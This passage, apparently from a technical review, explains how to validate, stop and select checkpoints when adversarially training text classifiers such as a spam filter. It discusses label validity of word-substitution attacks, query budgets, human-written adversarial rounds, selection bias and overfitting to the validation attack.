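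All the checkpoints of one run start from the same pretrained model, so this bias could affect all of them, but it is likely to affect the attacked checkpoint and its neighbours most. If the provider builds its stored set by attacking checkpoint 12, it will tend to choose a different checkpoint, even if 12 is the most robust.

Regenerating the set for each checkpoint avoids this bias, provided that the source texts, attack settings and computing limits stay the same. A provider that can use only a stored set should build it against several models that are not candidates, and keep the attacked messages that all of those models classified correctly. Even an outdated set can reveal when a later checkpoint has become vulnerable again to old attacks.

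### Checking the labels

An adversarial example is valid only if its correct label stays the same, and word substitutions often change that label. One attack in the TCAB collection turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic". The attack counted as a success because the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive, even though positive was the correct label for the new sentence.

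Early checks by the designers of attacks were reassuring. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 TextFooler examples from each of two tasks, and the labels matched the originals for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. Larger studies by other researchers have found more changed labels:

- Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Their labels matched the original for 71.9% of altered reviews and 88.8% of unaltered ones.
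- Asthana and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 5,581 attacked texts. The label survived in about 51% of cases for sentiment and 81% for abusive comments. They counted a neutral rating as a changed label, so these figures may be somewhat low.
- *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) covers attacks in which people chose the substitutions. Only 58% of the examples that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment, so human authorship does not guarantee a correct label.

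The choice of attack strongly affects whether adversarial examples keep their original labels. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler examples, which was not significantly different from their rate on unaltered reviews. For BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model, the figure was 55.4%, barely above chance. A language model proposes words that fit the sentence, so it can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits most sentences about a film equally well but reverses the label.

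The question reviewers are asked also affects how many attacks count as valid. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They showed people one substitution at a time and asked whether it preserved the meaning of the surrounding text. For TextFooler, only 24% of substitutions passed. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid, and treated the substitutions as independent. Under those assumptions, a TextFooler attack that changes two words has a 6% chance (0.24²) of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance.

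*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people to rate how well the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5, and requiring an average of at least 4. This test is sensible when the threat model requires attacks to preserve meaning, but it is stricter than a validation set needs. Changing "superb" to "decent" alters the meaning of a review, but the review is still positive. For choosing a checkpoint, it is more direct to ask people to label the text without showing them the original or the classifier's answer. The provider should include unattacked messages to measure how often labelers disagree with the original labels even without an attack.

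Wrong labels can make the provider choose a worse checkpoint. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reworded messages are no longer spam, but the validation set still labels them as spam:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Real spam blocked, out of 700 | 560 | 525 |
| Harmless messages blocked, out of 300 | 30 | 120 |
| Validation score, out of 1,000 | 590 | 645 |

Checkpoint A is better on both kinds of message, but B scores higher because the set counts blocking harmless mail as correct. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* suggests a similar explanation for one of its results. RoBERTa, usually the better model, appeared more vulnerable than BERT to a version of A2T that takes its substitutes from a language model. RoBERTa may have been more likely to change its prediction when a substitute changed the meaning of the text, and the experiment counted those changes as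 errors.

Keeping only the examples that fool a good model increases the share of mislabeled examples, because a correct prediction looks like an error when the label is wrong. In Nie and colleagues' data, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, but other people confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those cases. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left examples on which human annotators agreed less.

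Human review is practical for a stored set but much harder for one regenerated for each checkpoint. With three reviewers per message, a stored set of 500 messages needs 1,500 judgements. Regenerating it for 20 checkpoints raises that to 30,000. The provider could review a random sample from each checkpoint, and every message only for the shortlisted checkpoints. It could also favour attacks that leave the original text intact, such as added suffixes.

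Automatic checks can help, but people need to verify them. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) reports that the usual automatic constraints miss many invalid substitutions. According to *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (2024), up to 87.9% of the examples from existing attacks can be invalid even with such constraints. The researchers instead fine-tuned a language model to score validity, using 13,000 examples they prepared with GPT-4.

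### Budgeting the attack

A2T reduces the computation an attack needs. TextFooler ranks words for replacement by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the classifier, so a 200-word message needs 200 runs just for the ranking. A2T ranks all the words with a single gradient computation. It also checks similarity of meaning with a smaller model. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 seconds with TextFooler.

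The researchers also capped the number of times an attack could query the classifier. The cap was 200 queries per text for A2T during training and 5,000 for TextFooler during evaluation. If the spam provider applies those limits to 500 held-out messages and 20 checkpoints, the largest possible number of model calls is:

| Plan | Calculation | Maximum calls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack once, results stored | 500 × 5,000 + 500 × 20 | 2.51 million |
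| Cheap attack on every checkpoint | 500 × 20 × 200 | 2 million |
| Strong attack on every checkpoint | 500 × 20 × 5,000 | 50 million |
| Cheap attack on all, strong attack on the best three | 2 million + 500 × 3 × 5,000 | 9.5 million |

The last plan takes less than a fifth as many calls as running the strong attack throughout. It works only if the shortlist includes the checkpoint that does best under the strong attack, and a shortlist chosen with an attack that needs fewer calls can leave that checkpoint out. On Yelp, hardening BERT with A2T cut A2T's success rate from 25.4% to 11.5%, but TextFooler's rose slightly, as the earlier table shows. Both attacks substitute words, so even closely related attacks may rank the models differently. The provider could reduce the risk by adding a few checkpoints from other stages of training to the shortlist, or by running the strong attack on 50 messages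 at every checkpoint, which would take at most 5 million calls.

Attacks often use far fewer queries than the maximum because they stop when they succeed or run out of words to change. Wang and Lin found that TextFooler needed an average of 91 queries per one-sentence film review against an undefended model. At that rate, attacking 500 messages at all 20 checkpoints would take about 910,000 queries, and the provider would not need a shortlist.

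Attacks tend to need more queries as a model becomes more robust. With the strongest defence in Wang and Lin's benchmark, the average number of queries rose to 164 for the film reviews and from 152 to 385 for a sentence-pair task. The provider should therefore use a late checkpoint to estimate how many queries it will need. It should also check how many attacks stop at the query cap. If many do, a checkpoint may look robust only because the attack ran out of queries.

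### Human-written examples in rounds

People can find weaknesses that a word-substitution program would miss, and need few attempts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people used 10.9 queries on average to fool the classifier, while some automatic attacks needed thousands. But people can't rewrite hundreds of messages for every checkpoint, so developers usually collect human attacks in rounds and store them.

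Adversarial NLI is the precedent for building an adversarial validation set. Each writer received a passage and a target label, wrote a statement to match, and saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked each statement that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, Nie and colleagues split the new data into training, validation and test sets, then trained a stronger model for the next round.

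| Round | Model attacked | Training | Validation | Test | Confirmed model errors, as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | 45,460 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several copies | 100,459 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The validation and test sets contain only confirmed model errors, while the training sets also include statements that the model classified correctly. The second round used new passages, so the writers could not produce variants of earlier examples. Nie and colleagues also had some writers contribute only to the test set, because a model can learn a particular writer's habits.

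Adversarial NLI describes the effect of using new writers as negligible, but its results suggest a small one. Models that had not trained on any Adversarial NLI data scored about the same on examples from writers reserved for the test set as on the whole test set, while models trained on all three rounds scored three to five points lower on the reserved writers' examples. A team with enough writers should therefore split its data by writer as well as by source text.

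Each round's examples reflect the weaknesses of the model the writers faced. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains that if the first model struggles with numbers, writers will produce many examples about numbers, and a model trained on them should improve. In Nie and colleagues' analysis, numerical reasoning appeared in 38% of the first round's validation examples, 32% of the second's, and a still smaller share of the third's. A developer who validated only on first-round examples would give a lot of weight to a problem that later training had partly fixed.

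Nie and colleagues used the first round's validation set to choose settings for the second round's model. The chosen type of model scored 68.7% on the first round's test set and 19.3% on the second's. This drop exaggerates the model's weakness, because the second set contains only statements that had fooled such a model. The share of all examples that were confirmed errors is a fairer measure, and it fell from 18.3% to 8.1% between the two rounds. Even this comparison is not controlled, because the passages and the number of permitted tries also changed.

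A team that wants to compare rounds could keep one model fixed as a reference. The team could then tell whether the writers are getting better at attacking, which a changing model would obscure. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment in which one group of writers faced a model that the researchers updated after every round and another group faced the original model throughout.

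In the second round of Adversarial NLI, writers took an average of 355 seconds to produce each confirmed model error, so a validation set of 1,000 would take about 99 hours to write. Because the examples take so long to collect, a small team may put nearly all of them into training. It will then have to choose a checkpoint using automatic attacks alone, which may miss the weaknesses that people found.

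## Choosing the measure and the stopping rule

A developer with an adversarial validation set still has to decide what to measure on it and when to stop training. The usual measures are robust loss, robust accuracy, attack success rate and false negative rate, and the best checkpoint in a run can depend on which one is used. Each measure is also subject to sampling error, so the checkpoint with the best score may be ahead partly by chance. The evidence on the measures comes from text classifiers, while the work on the role of chance comes mostly from statistical theory, image classifiers and small tabular datasets, though the same arithmetic applies to text.

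### Loss and accuracy can disagree

Robust loss, the average loss on the attacked validation texts, can rise while robust accuracy holds steady, because a model can make the same mistakes with more confidence. It can also fall while accuracy gets worse. Suppose a spam filter's validation set contains just two attacked messages, and three checkpoints give the correct labels these probabilities:

| Checkpoint | Message 1 | Message 2 | Robust loss | Robust accuracy |
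|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 50% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 50% |
| C | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0% |

From A to B, robust accuracy stays at 50% but the loss more than doubles. The loss on message 1 was only 0.36, so it could fall by at most that much, while the loss on message 2 has no upper limit. The confident mistake on message 2 therefore outweighs the improvement on message 1. From B to C, the loss falls by more than half, even though C gets both messages wrong.

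Loss and robust accuracy also conflicted in Zhu and Rao's dropout experiments. With 10% to 40% of the network switched off, robust accuracy was roughly 76% to 84% even though the loss rose. With 70% to 90% switched off, the loss fell during training but was still high, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and robust accuracy never got above about 75%. A two-class model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so these models may have lowered their loss mainly by becoming less sure of their answers. A falling loss is therefore a good sign only if robust accuracy is rising too.

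Loss does have one advantage. It registers a prediction that is drifting towards an error before the label changes, which helps when the validation set is small. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used a compromise that they call the smoothed error rate:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-y_i\tanh(\gamma f(x_i))\big]$$

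Here $n$ is the number of examples, $y_i$ is the correct label, written as +1 or −1, and the sign of $f(x_i)$ gives the model's prediction. A confident correct answer adds almost nothing to the error, a borderline answer counts as half an error, and a confident mistake counts as at most one error. The constant $\gamma$, which they set to 8, controls how sharply the count changes near the borderline. They used the measure to make their plots clearer, but it could also serve as a stopping signal that no single mistake can dominate.

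The meaning of robust loss also depends on when the attack stops. PGD keeps increasing the loss for a fixed number of steps, but TextFooler stops once the predicted label changes. The loss on a successful TextFooler attack is therefore often only a little above 0.69, even if further substitutions would have raised it much more. Robust accuracy is better for choosing a checkpoint under attacks that stop this way. The loss is still worth plotting, because a rising loss with steady accuracy can be a sign of confident mistakes that changing the threshold would not fix.

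### Attack success rate and false negative rate

The attack success rate can make a checkpoint look better than it is when the checkpoint has become worse at classifying ordinary texts. *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an example with sentences from film reviews. Under the TextBugger attack, a classifier trained on perturbed embeddings had 93.9% clean accuracy and 32.0% robust accuracy. A classifier trained on word substitutions was worse on both measures, at 89.5% and 30.7%, but its attack success rate was slightly lower, and therefore better, at 65.5% against 65.9%. This difference is tiny, but it could be larger in a run where clean accuracy falls steadily.

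For a spam filter, the false negative rate is often closest to what the provider cares about, since spammers gain little from getting legitimate mail blocked. If every validation message is spam, selecting by false negative rate gives the same checkpoint as selecting by robust accuracy. The results can differ when the set also includes attacked legitimate messages, because robust accuracy then counts false positives as well.

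The false negative rate depends on the threshold, the spam score above which the filter blocks a message. Suppose the provider compares two checkpoints at a threshold of 0.5, then raises the threshold for the second one:

| | Checkpoint X, threshold 0.5 | Checkpoint Y, threshold 0.5 | Checkpoint Y, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked spam missed | 20% | 12% | 26% |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 1% | 4% | 1% |

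At a threshold of 0.5, Y seems better, but only because it blocks four times as much legitimate mail. When both checkpoints block 1% of legitimate mail, X misses less spam. The provider should therefore use unattacked legitimate messages to set each checkpoint's threshold so that all checkpoints block the same share, and keep those thresholds fixed during the attack. With 1,000 legitimate messages, a 1% limit allows only ten blocked messages, so the threshold will be somewhat uncertain.

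The attack must also target the threshold the filter uses. If the filter blocks messages scoring above 0.3 and the attack stops once the score drops below 0.5, many attacks will appear to fail even though a few more substitutions might have worked. A provider that runs several attacks needs a rule for combining the results, such as the average or the worst.

### A stopping procedure

The following procedure uses robust accuracy, but a false negative rate at a fixed threshold would work the same way. *Patience* is the number of consecutive evaluations without improvement that the developer will accept.

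1. Before training, choose the validation texts, the attack and its query limit, a minimum clean accuracy (the floor), and the patience.
2. After each epoch, save the checkpoint and measure its clean accuracy.
3. If the clean accuracy is at or above the floor, attack the validation texts and calculate the robust accuracy.
4. If the robust accuracy is the highest so far, record the checkpoint as the best and reset the count to zero. Otherwise, or if the checkpoint missed the floor, add one to the count.
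5. Stop when the count reaches the patience or the training budget runs out, and keep the recorded checkpoint.

The count should start only after a checkpoint has passed the floor, because the classifier may still be learning the basic task early in training. If no checkpoint passes, the developer should change the training rather than lower the floor to suit the results.

Suppose the spam provider sets a floor of 94% and a patience of 3:

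| Epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 41% | 0 |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 0 |
| 3 | 96% | 52% | 0 |
| 4 | 96% | 51% | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 53% | 0 |
| 6 | 95% | 50% | 1 |
| 7 | 94% | 49% | 2 |
| 8 | 94% | 48% | 3 |

Training stops after epoch 8, and the provider keeps the checkpoint from epoch 5. With a patience of 1, training would have stopped after epoch 4 and the provider would have kept epoch 3. With a floor of 96%, epoch 5 would not have qualified, so training would have stopped after epoch 6 and the provider would have kept epoch 3.

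More patience requires more training and more attacks, but too little can end a run before its best checkpoint. The right amount depends partly on the learning rate schedule. When Rice and colleagues trained image classifiers with a learning rate that rose and then fell, robust performance improved and then worsened during both phases. The best checkpoint came near the end of the second phase, so a rule with too little patience could have stopped training after the earlier peak. Developers who train text classifiers on similar schedules should set the patience high enough that training continues until the rate has come down. On a short run, it may be simpler to train to the end and choose from all the saved checkpoints.

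### When the leading checkpoints are too close to separate

If the provider measured robust accuracy on 600 attacked messages, the standard error of the score at epoch 5 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53\times 0.47}{600}}\approx 0.020$$

or about 2 percentage points. Epochs 3, 4 and 5 scored 52%, 51% and 53%, so the provider can't tell which is best. If the errors at different epochs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 2.9 points. Even the five-point drop from epoch 5 to epoch 8 would then be less than two standard errors.

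A *paired comparison* is more precise because it looks at the same messages under both checkpoints. The messages that both classify correctly or both get wrong say nothing about which checkpoint is better, so only the others matter. Suppose epoch 5 catches 60 attacked messages that epoch 8 misses, and epoch 8 catches 30 that epoch 5 misses. The difference is 30 out of 600, or 5 points. Its standard error is

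$$\frac{\sqrt{60+30-(60-30)^2/600}}{600}\approx 0.016$$

The drop is now more than three standard errors, which is good evidence of a real decline. But if epochs 3 and 5 disagree on 60 messages, with epoch 5 right on 33 of them and epoch 3 on 27, the difference is 1 point with a standard error of 1.3, so the two epochs remain tied.

Pairing helps only when checkpoints tend to fail on the same messages, and regenerating the attacks can weaken this tendency. In Penman's experiment with a generative model, the items on which GCG succeeded at two points in training overlapped hardly more than by chance, so pairing would have gained almost nothing. With only 50 items, this is only weak evidence, but the provider can count the disagreements between checkpoints in its own data. Repeating the attack with different random seeds and averaging the results for each message would also reduce the noise.

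The provider should choose a rule for ties before it sees the scores. Several are reasonable, and they lead to different choices in the invented run:

- Among checkpoints within one standard error of the best, keep the one with the highest clean accuracy. Epochs 3 and 4 both have 96%, and epoch 3 wins on robust accuracy.
- Replace the recorded checkpoint only if a new one beats it by at least 2 points. Epoch 3 wins again, because epoch 5 is only 1 point better, and training stops after epoch 6.
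- Average each score with those of the epochs before and after it. The average centred on epoch 4 is the highest, at 52%.

Averaging is useful when scores vary a lot between epochs, which is why Rice and colleagues averaged their ImageNet curves over ten epochs. In their run with 500,000 extra images, where robust error varied by almost 10 points between epochs, averaging would have shown the general trend but hidden the unusually good checkpoints. A developer who wants to keep such a checkpoint should attack it again on new messages.

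The random seed also adds luck, because it affects the order of the training data and the starting values of any newly added weights. Repeating the run with several seeds shows whether the best epoch is usually around 3 or 5, and whether a change to the training method helps consistently. The data split matters too. Cawley and Talbot compared two kinds of classifier on 100 random splits of one small dataset. One was better on 64 splits and the other on 36, so a single split could easily have favoured the classifier that was worse on average.

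Repeating training with different seeds also gives the provider more checkpoints to choose from. Three runs of eight epochs produce 24, and the highest of 24 scores is likely to be more inflated than the highest of eight.

### How much the winning score exaggerates

Suppose $K$ checkpoints all truly miss the same share $p$ of attacked spam, and the provider measures each on $n$ messages. Each measured rate equals $p$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the lowest measured miss rate will on average be too low by

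$$g(K)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $g(K)$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, derive a more general version that allows the errors to be correlated.

For 25 models that all miss 20% of harmful examples, $g(25)$ is about 1.97. With 100 harmful examples, the standard error is 4 points, so the best-scoring model appears to miss only about 12%, which is about 7.9 points below its true rate. With 1,000 examples, the gap is about 2.5 points.

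| Models | $g(K)$ | Exaggeration with 100 examples | Exaggeration with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 25 | 1.97 | 7.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 points | 3.2 points |

Increasing the number of models from 25 to 100 raises the exaggeration by about a quarter, while using ten times as many examples cuts it by two-thirds. But a larger set does not help if the checkpoint resists only the attack used for validation.

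Checkpoints from one run usually produce less exaggeration than this, because their errors are correlated. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy messages, all the scores rise together, which has no effect on which checkpoint wins. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints can create a false winner. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the exaggeration becomes

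$$g(K)\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the figures for 25 models fall by half, to 3.9 points with 100 examples and 1.2 with 1,000.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured how similar the errors of 66 image classifiers were. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of unattacked images, compared with an expected 62% if their errors were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.6, enough to cut the exaggeration by more than a third. These models were trained separately and had different designs, so checkpoints from one run probably agree even more. Regenerated attacks may reduce that agreement, as they did in Penman's experiment.

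Real differences between checkpoints also reduce the exaggeration. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes to a language model and keep the one with the best score. On a fresh validation set, the expected exaggeration is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,g(K)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences. Suppose the scores of 25 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling error alone would produce 2. Then $h^2$ is $1-4/9$, or about 0.56, and the best score is about 2.6 points too high. If the checkpoints had all been equally good, with the same sampling error, it would have been 3.9 points too high.

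The paper also analyzes what happens when a system accepts a single change only if it appears to help. The same analysis applies to the stopping procedure. If a new checkpoint is truly 2 points worse than the recorded best, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points, the new checkpoint will look better about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates its relative performance by about 3 points on average, so a loss of 2 points looks like a gain of about 1. Requiring a minimum improvement makes such mistakes less common.

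### Tuning on the same validation set

Choosing a model for a lucky score inflates the reported result, and if the candidates differ in quality, it can also leave the developer with a worse model. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that low variance in a selection measure matters at least as much as being right on average. A measure that scores every model 3 points too high still ranks them correctly, but a noisy measure that is right on average may not.

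They demonstrated the problem with artificial data, for which they could calculate the true error. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points and tuned a classifier's settings on each by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The cross-validation error kept falling during tuning, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the settings had begun to fit chance patterns in the sample. In a separate test, they chose settings using 100 random validation sets of 64 points and 100 of 256. The settings chosen with the larger sets were much closer to the best ones, and fewer of them were bad.

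Tuning more settings made overfitting to the selection measure worse. On a dataset of heart patients, one version of the classifier had two settings to tune and the other had 14, including one for each of 13 measurements. The version with 14 settings did better on the selection measure, with an average squared error of 37.0 against 42.6, but it misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. These were small datasets and an older type of classifier. Choosing from eight checkpoints in one run leaves much less room for overfitting than tuning 14 settings, but a developer who also tunes the learning rate, the attack strength and the share of adversarial data can soon have hundreds of candidates.

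The risk grows when earlier scores determine what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give an extreme example with random labels, where no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They used 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 random features. They kept only features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in training. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, because they had used that set to pick the features.

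Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, limits what the developer learns from the held-out set. When the developer asks for a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training figure. If they differ by more than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the held-out figure with further noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering. With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the false result in the experiment.

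It is less suited to adversarial training, where the gap between training and held-out robust accuracy is often large, as it was for Zhu and Rao's models. With a threshold of 4 points, almost every checkpoint would use part of the budget, and the developer would get noisy scores from a set that may already be small.

Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the ways developers reuse held-out data. This reuse carries limited risk in a single run with fixed settings, because the validation scores determine when training ends and which checkpoint to keep but don't affect the weights of any checkpoint. The risk is greater when the provider looks at the robust accuracy curve, changes the learning rate, trains again, and repeats this many times with the same validation messages.

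*BRIDGE* (2026), which concerns updates to medical prediction models, describes three ways to correct an inflated score. *Nested cross-validation* repeats training and selection on different parts of the data, but it estimates how well that process works rather than how good the chosen model is. *Post-selection inference* adjusts the statistics for how the developer chose the model. *Cross-fitting* uses separate data to choose the model and to evaluate it. For one adversarially trained classifier, an untouched test set is usually the simplest solution. Nested cross-validation would require many more training runs, each with its own attacks.

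### The small cost of honest selection on images

These warnings are compatible with the result of Rice and colleagues, whose robust error was only 0.2 points worse (46.9% against 46.7%) when they chose a checkpoint on 1,000 validation images. A score from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the run had 200 epochs. If all the checkpoints had been equally good and the errors in their scores independent, the best validation score would have been about 4 points better than the true score.

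The 0.2 points measure how much robustness the developer lost by picking the wrong checkpoint. That loss can be small even when the winning validation score is inflated, because several neighbouring checkpoints may be almost equally good. In this experiment the validation curve also closely followed the test curve. The developer didn't need the validation set to rank neighbouring epochs correctly, only to show that the ones at the end were much worse. The comparison isn't exact, since 46.7% is the lowest of many scores on the test set and is probably slightly too low itself.

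The same paper shows how much the stopping rule can affect comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran it themselves, the error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. Ordinary PGD training with the same network reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint under the same kind of attack. They chose these checkpoints on test data, so the best-checkpoint errors are somewhat too low for both methods. Still, stopping early lowered the error of TRADES by 6.5 points, while the two methods' best results were only 1.8 points apart, so a fair comparison has to use the same stopping rule for both.

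A text classifier could lose more than 0.2 points, because the provider may have only 300 attacked messages and a few checkpoints, and the best epoch may be much better than the ones next to it.

### When the validation set helps to train the model

Xu and colleagues use the adversarial validation set during training to weight the training examples. Their method, WETAR, trains a text classifier on clean examples and chooses the weights that should most reduce the loss on a validation set of clean and attacked texts. They set aside a tenth of the training data for this validation set and by default attacked half of its texts, so the method needs far fewer attacks than adversarial training on the full dataset.

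At each training step, the program draws a batch of training texts and a batch of validation texts. It calculates how a small update on each training text would change the validation loss. Texts that would lower it get positive weights, and the others get zero. Up to a constant factor that makes the weights in a batch add up to one, the weight of training text $i$ is

$$w_i \propto \max\big(0,\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_i\big)$$

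where $L_i$ is the loss on that text and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation batch. The product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that learning from the training text should also help on the validation texts. The program then updates the model using the weighted losses. This takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

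Xu and colleagues tried both a stored validation set and one that they regenerated every epoch or two. The table gives the percentage of test texts that BERT still classified correctly under attack by TextFooler. They also used TextFooler to attack the validation set and to make training examples for the comparison method.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on attacked texts | WETAR, stored set | WETAR, regenerated set |
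|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 5.6 | 17.8 | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 8.3 | 14.3 | 30.4 | 24.9 |
| News articles (AG News) | 19.6 | 41.1 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about 1 point of ordinary training. Regenerating the validation set helped on two datasets but not on MR, the smallest. Xu and colleagues suggest that a changing validation set needs more training than MR allowed. To their surprise, the method also improved robustness somewhat even when the validation set contained no attacked texts. They think the weights stop the model from fitting its training data too closely, much as flooding does.

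WETAR's validation set no longer counts as held out, because its gradients affect the training weights. Changing the label of one validation text could therefore change the final model, whereas in ordinary early stopping it could only change which saved checkpoint the developer keeps. A choice among eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits of information about the validation set, which, by Dwork and colleagues' analysis, limits how far the choice can overfit. On SST-2, WETAR takes about 19,000 training steps over ten epochs and uses 256 validation texts at each step, so it uses each validation text several hundred times.

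A good score on those texts therefore shows mainly that training succeeded. It can't show whether the model has started to memorise them, which a stopping rule must detect. The results in the table avoid this problem because they come from separate test texts.

Xu and colleagues stop training when the weights change little from one epoch to the next, but the validation set also determines those weights. Stopping still matters, because robustness fell somewhat near the end of training with regenerated attacks on MR. Xu and colleagues suggest that attacks on an already robust model had to change the texts so much that training on the results became harmful. A provider using this method should divide its source messages into four groups, for training, setting the weights, choosing the checkpoint and final testing. A provider with few human-written attacks may not be able to fill all four.

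## How a classifier overfits to the attack used for validation

Overfitting to the validation attack happens when a developer keeps a checkpoint that resists that attack but not others in the threat model. There are at least three ways a classifier can do well against one attack without becoming robust. It can learn to recognise traces the attack leaves in the text. It can make the attack's search miss errors that are still there. Or it can learn to resist only changes of the size, or in the position, it saw in training. Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers, but the clearest case of a sudden collapse in robustness comes from image classifiers.

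### Why more examples of the same attack do not help

Let $V_k$ be checkpoint $k$'s true robust accuracy under the validation attack, which the developer could measure exactly with unlimited messages. Let $T_k$ be its robust accuracy when the attacker may use anything in the threat model. The measured score $\hat V_k$ differs from $T_k$ by

$$\hat V_k - T_k = (\hat V_k - V_k) + (V_k - T_k)$$

The first bracketed term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the validation set grows. The second depends on the attack and stays the same no matter how many validation messages the developer uses. It leads to a wrong choice only if it differs between checkpoints. For example, if every checkpoint lost 20 points when attackers had more options, the ranking would not change.

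Suppose the spam provider has two checkpoints with these true robust accuracies:

| | Checkpoint P | Checkpoint Q |
|---|---|---|
| Under word swaps | 70% | 64% |
| Under any attack in the threat model | 40% | 55% |

Q is the better filter, but if the provider validates with word swaps on 200 messages and the two checkpoints' errors are independent, P will score higher about 90% of the time. With 2,000 messages, P will score higher almost every time, so a larger validation set makes the provider more likely to choose the worse filter.

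### Recognising the attack's traces

Word-substitution attacks tend to produce odd synonyms, and suffix searches often produce gibberish. A spam filter trained on messages like "Your gratuitous accolade is primed to gather" could learn that stilted wording means spam. It would then catch held-out spam from the same attack, because those messages are also stilted, but miss fluent spam written by a person.

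The filter is especially likely to learn this shortcut if the provider attacks only spam during training, because every stilted message is then spam. To check for it, the provider can make similar substitutions in legitimate mail. If the filter blocks much more of that mail after the substitutions, it is probably reacting to the stilted wording. Adding reworded legitimate mail to the training data would make the shortcut less useful.

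Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how far training on one attack helps against others in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa on short film reviews together with examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that alters individual characters. They also tried training at a high *temperature*, dividing the model's raw class scores by a large number (here 200) before turning them into probabilities. This pushes the model to learn raw scores that are further apart. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. BAE, PWWS and TextFooler are attacks that substitute words.

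| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on DeepWordBug at high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 26.1 | 31.4 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 22.4 | 26.9 |

Training on DeepWordBug raised accuracy by 17 points against that attack but by only 3 to 6 points against the others. The experiment can't show whether the model learned to spot DeepWordBug's misspellings or became better at reading misspelled words. Either way, a developer who validated with DeepWordBug would have preferred the model in the middle column by one point. That lead is well within the variation that Raina and colleagues report, and the model in the right column did better against all three other attacks.

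Validating on one attack can still work well when the training data contains none of its examples. When Raina and colleagues trained without adversarial examples and varied the temperature, robustness peaked at similar temperatures for all four attacks, so a developer could have tuned the temperature with any one of them. The risk of overfitting is greater when the same attack supplies both the training and the validation examples.

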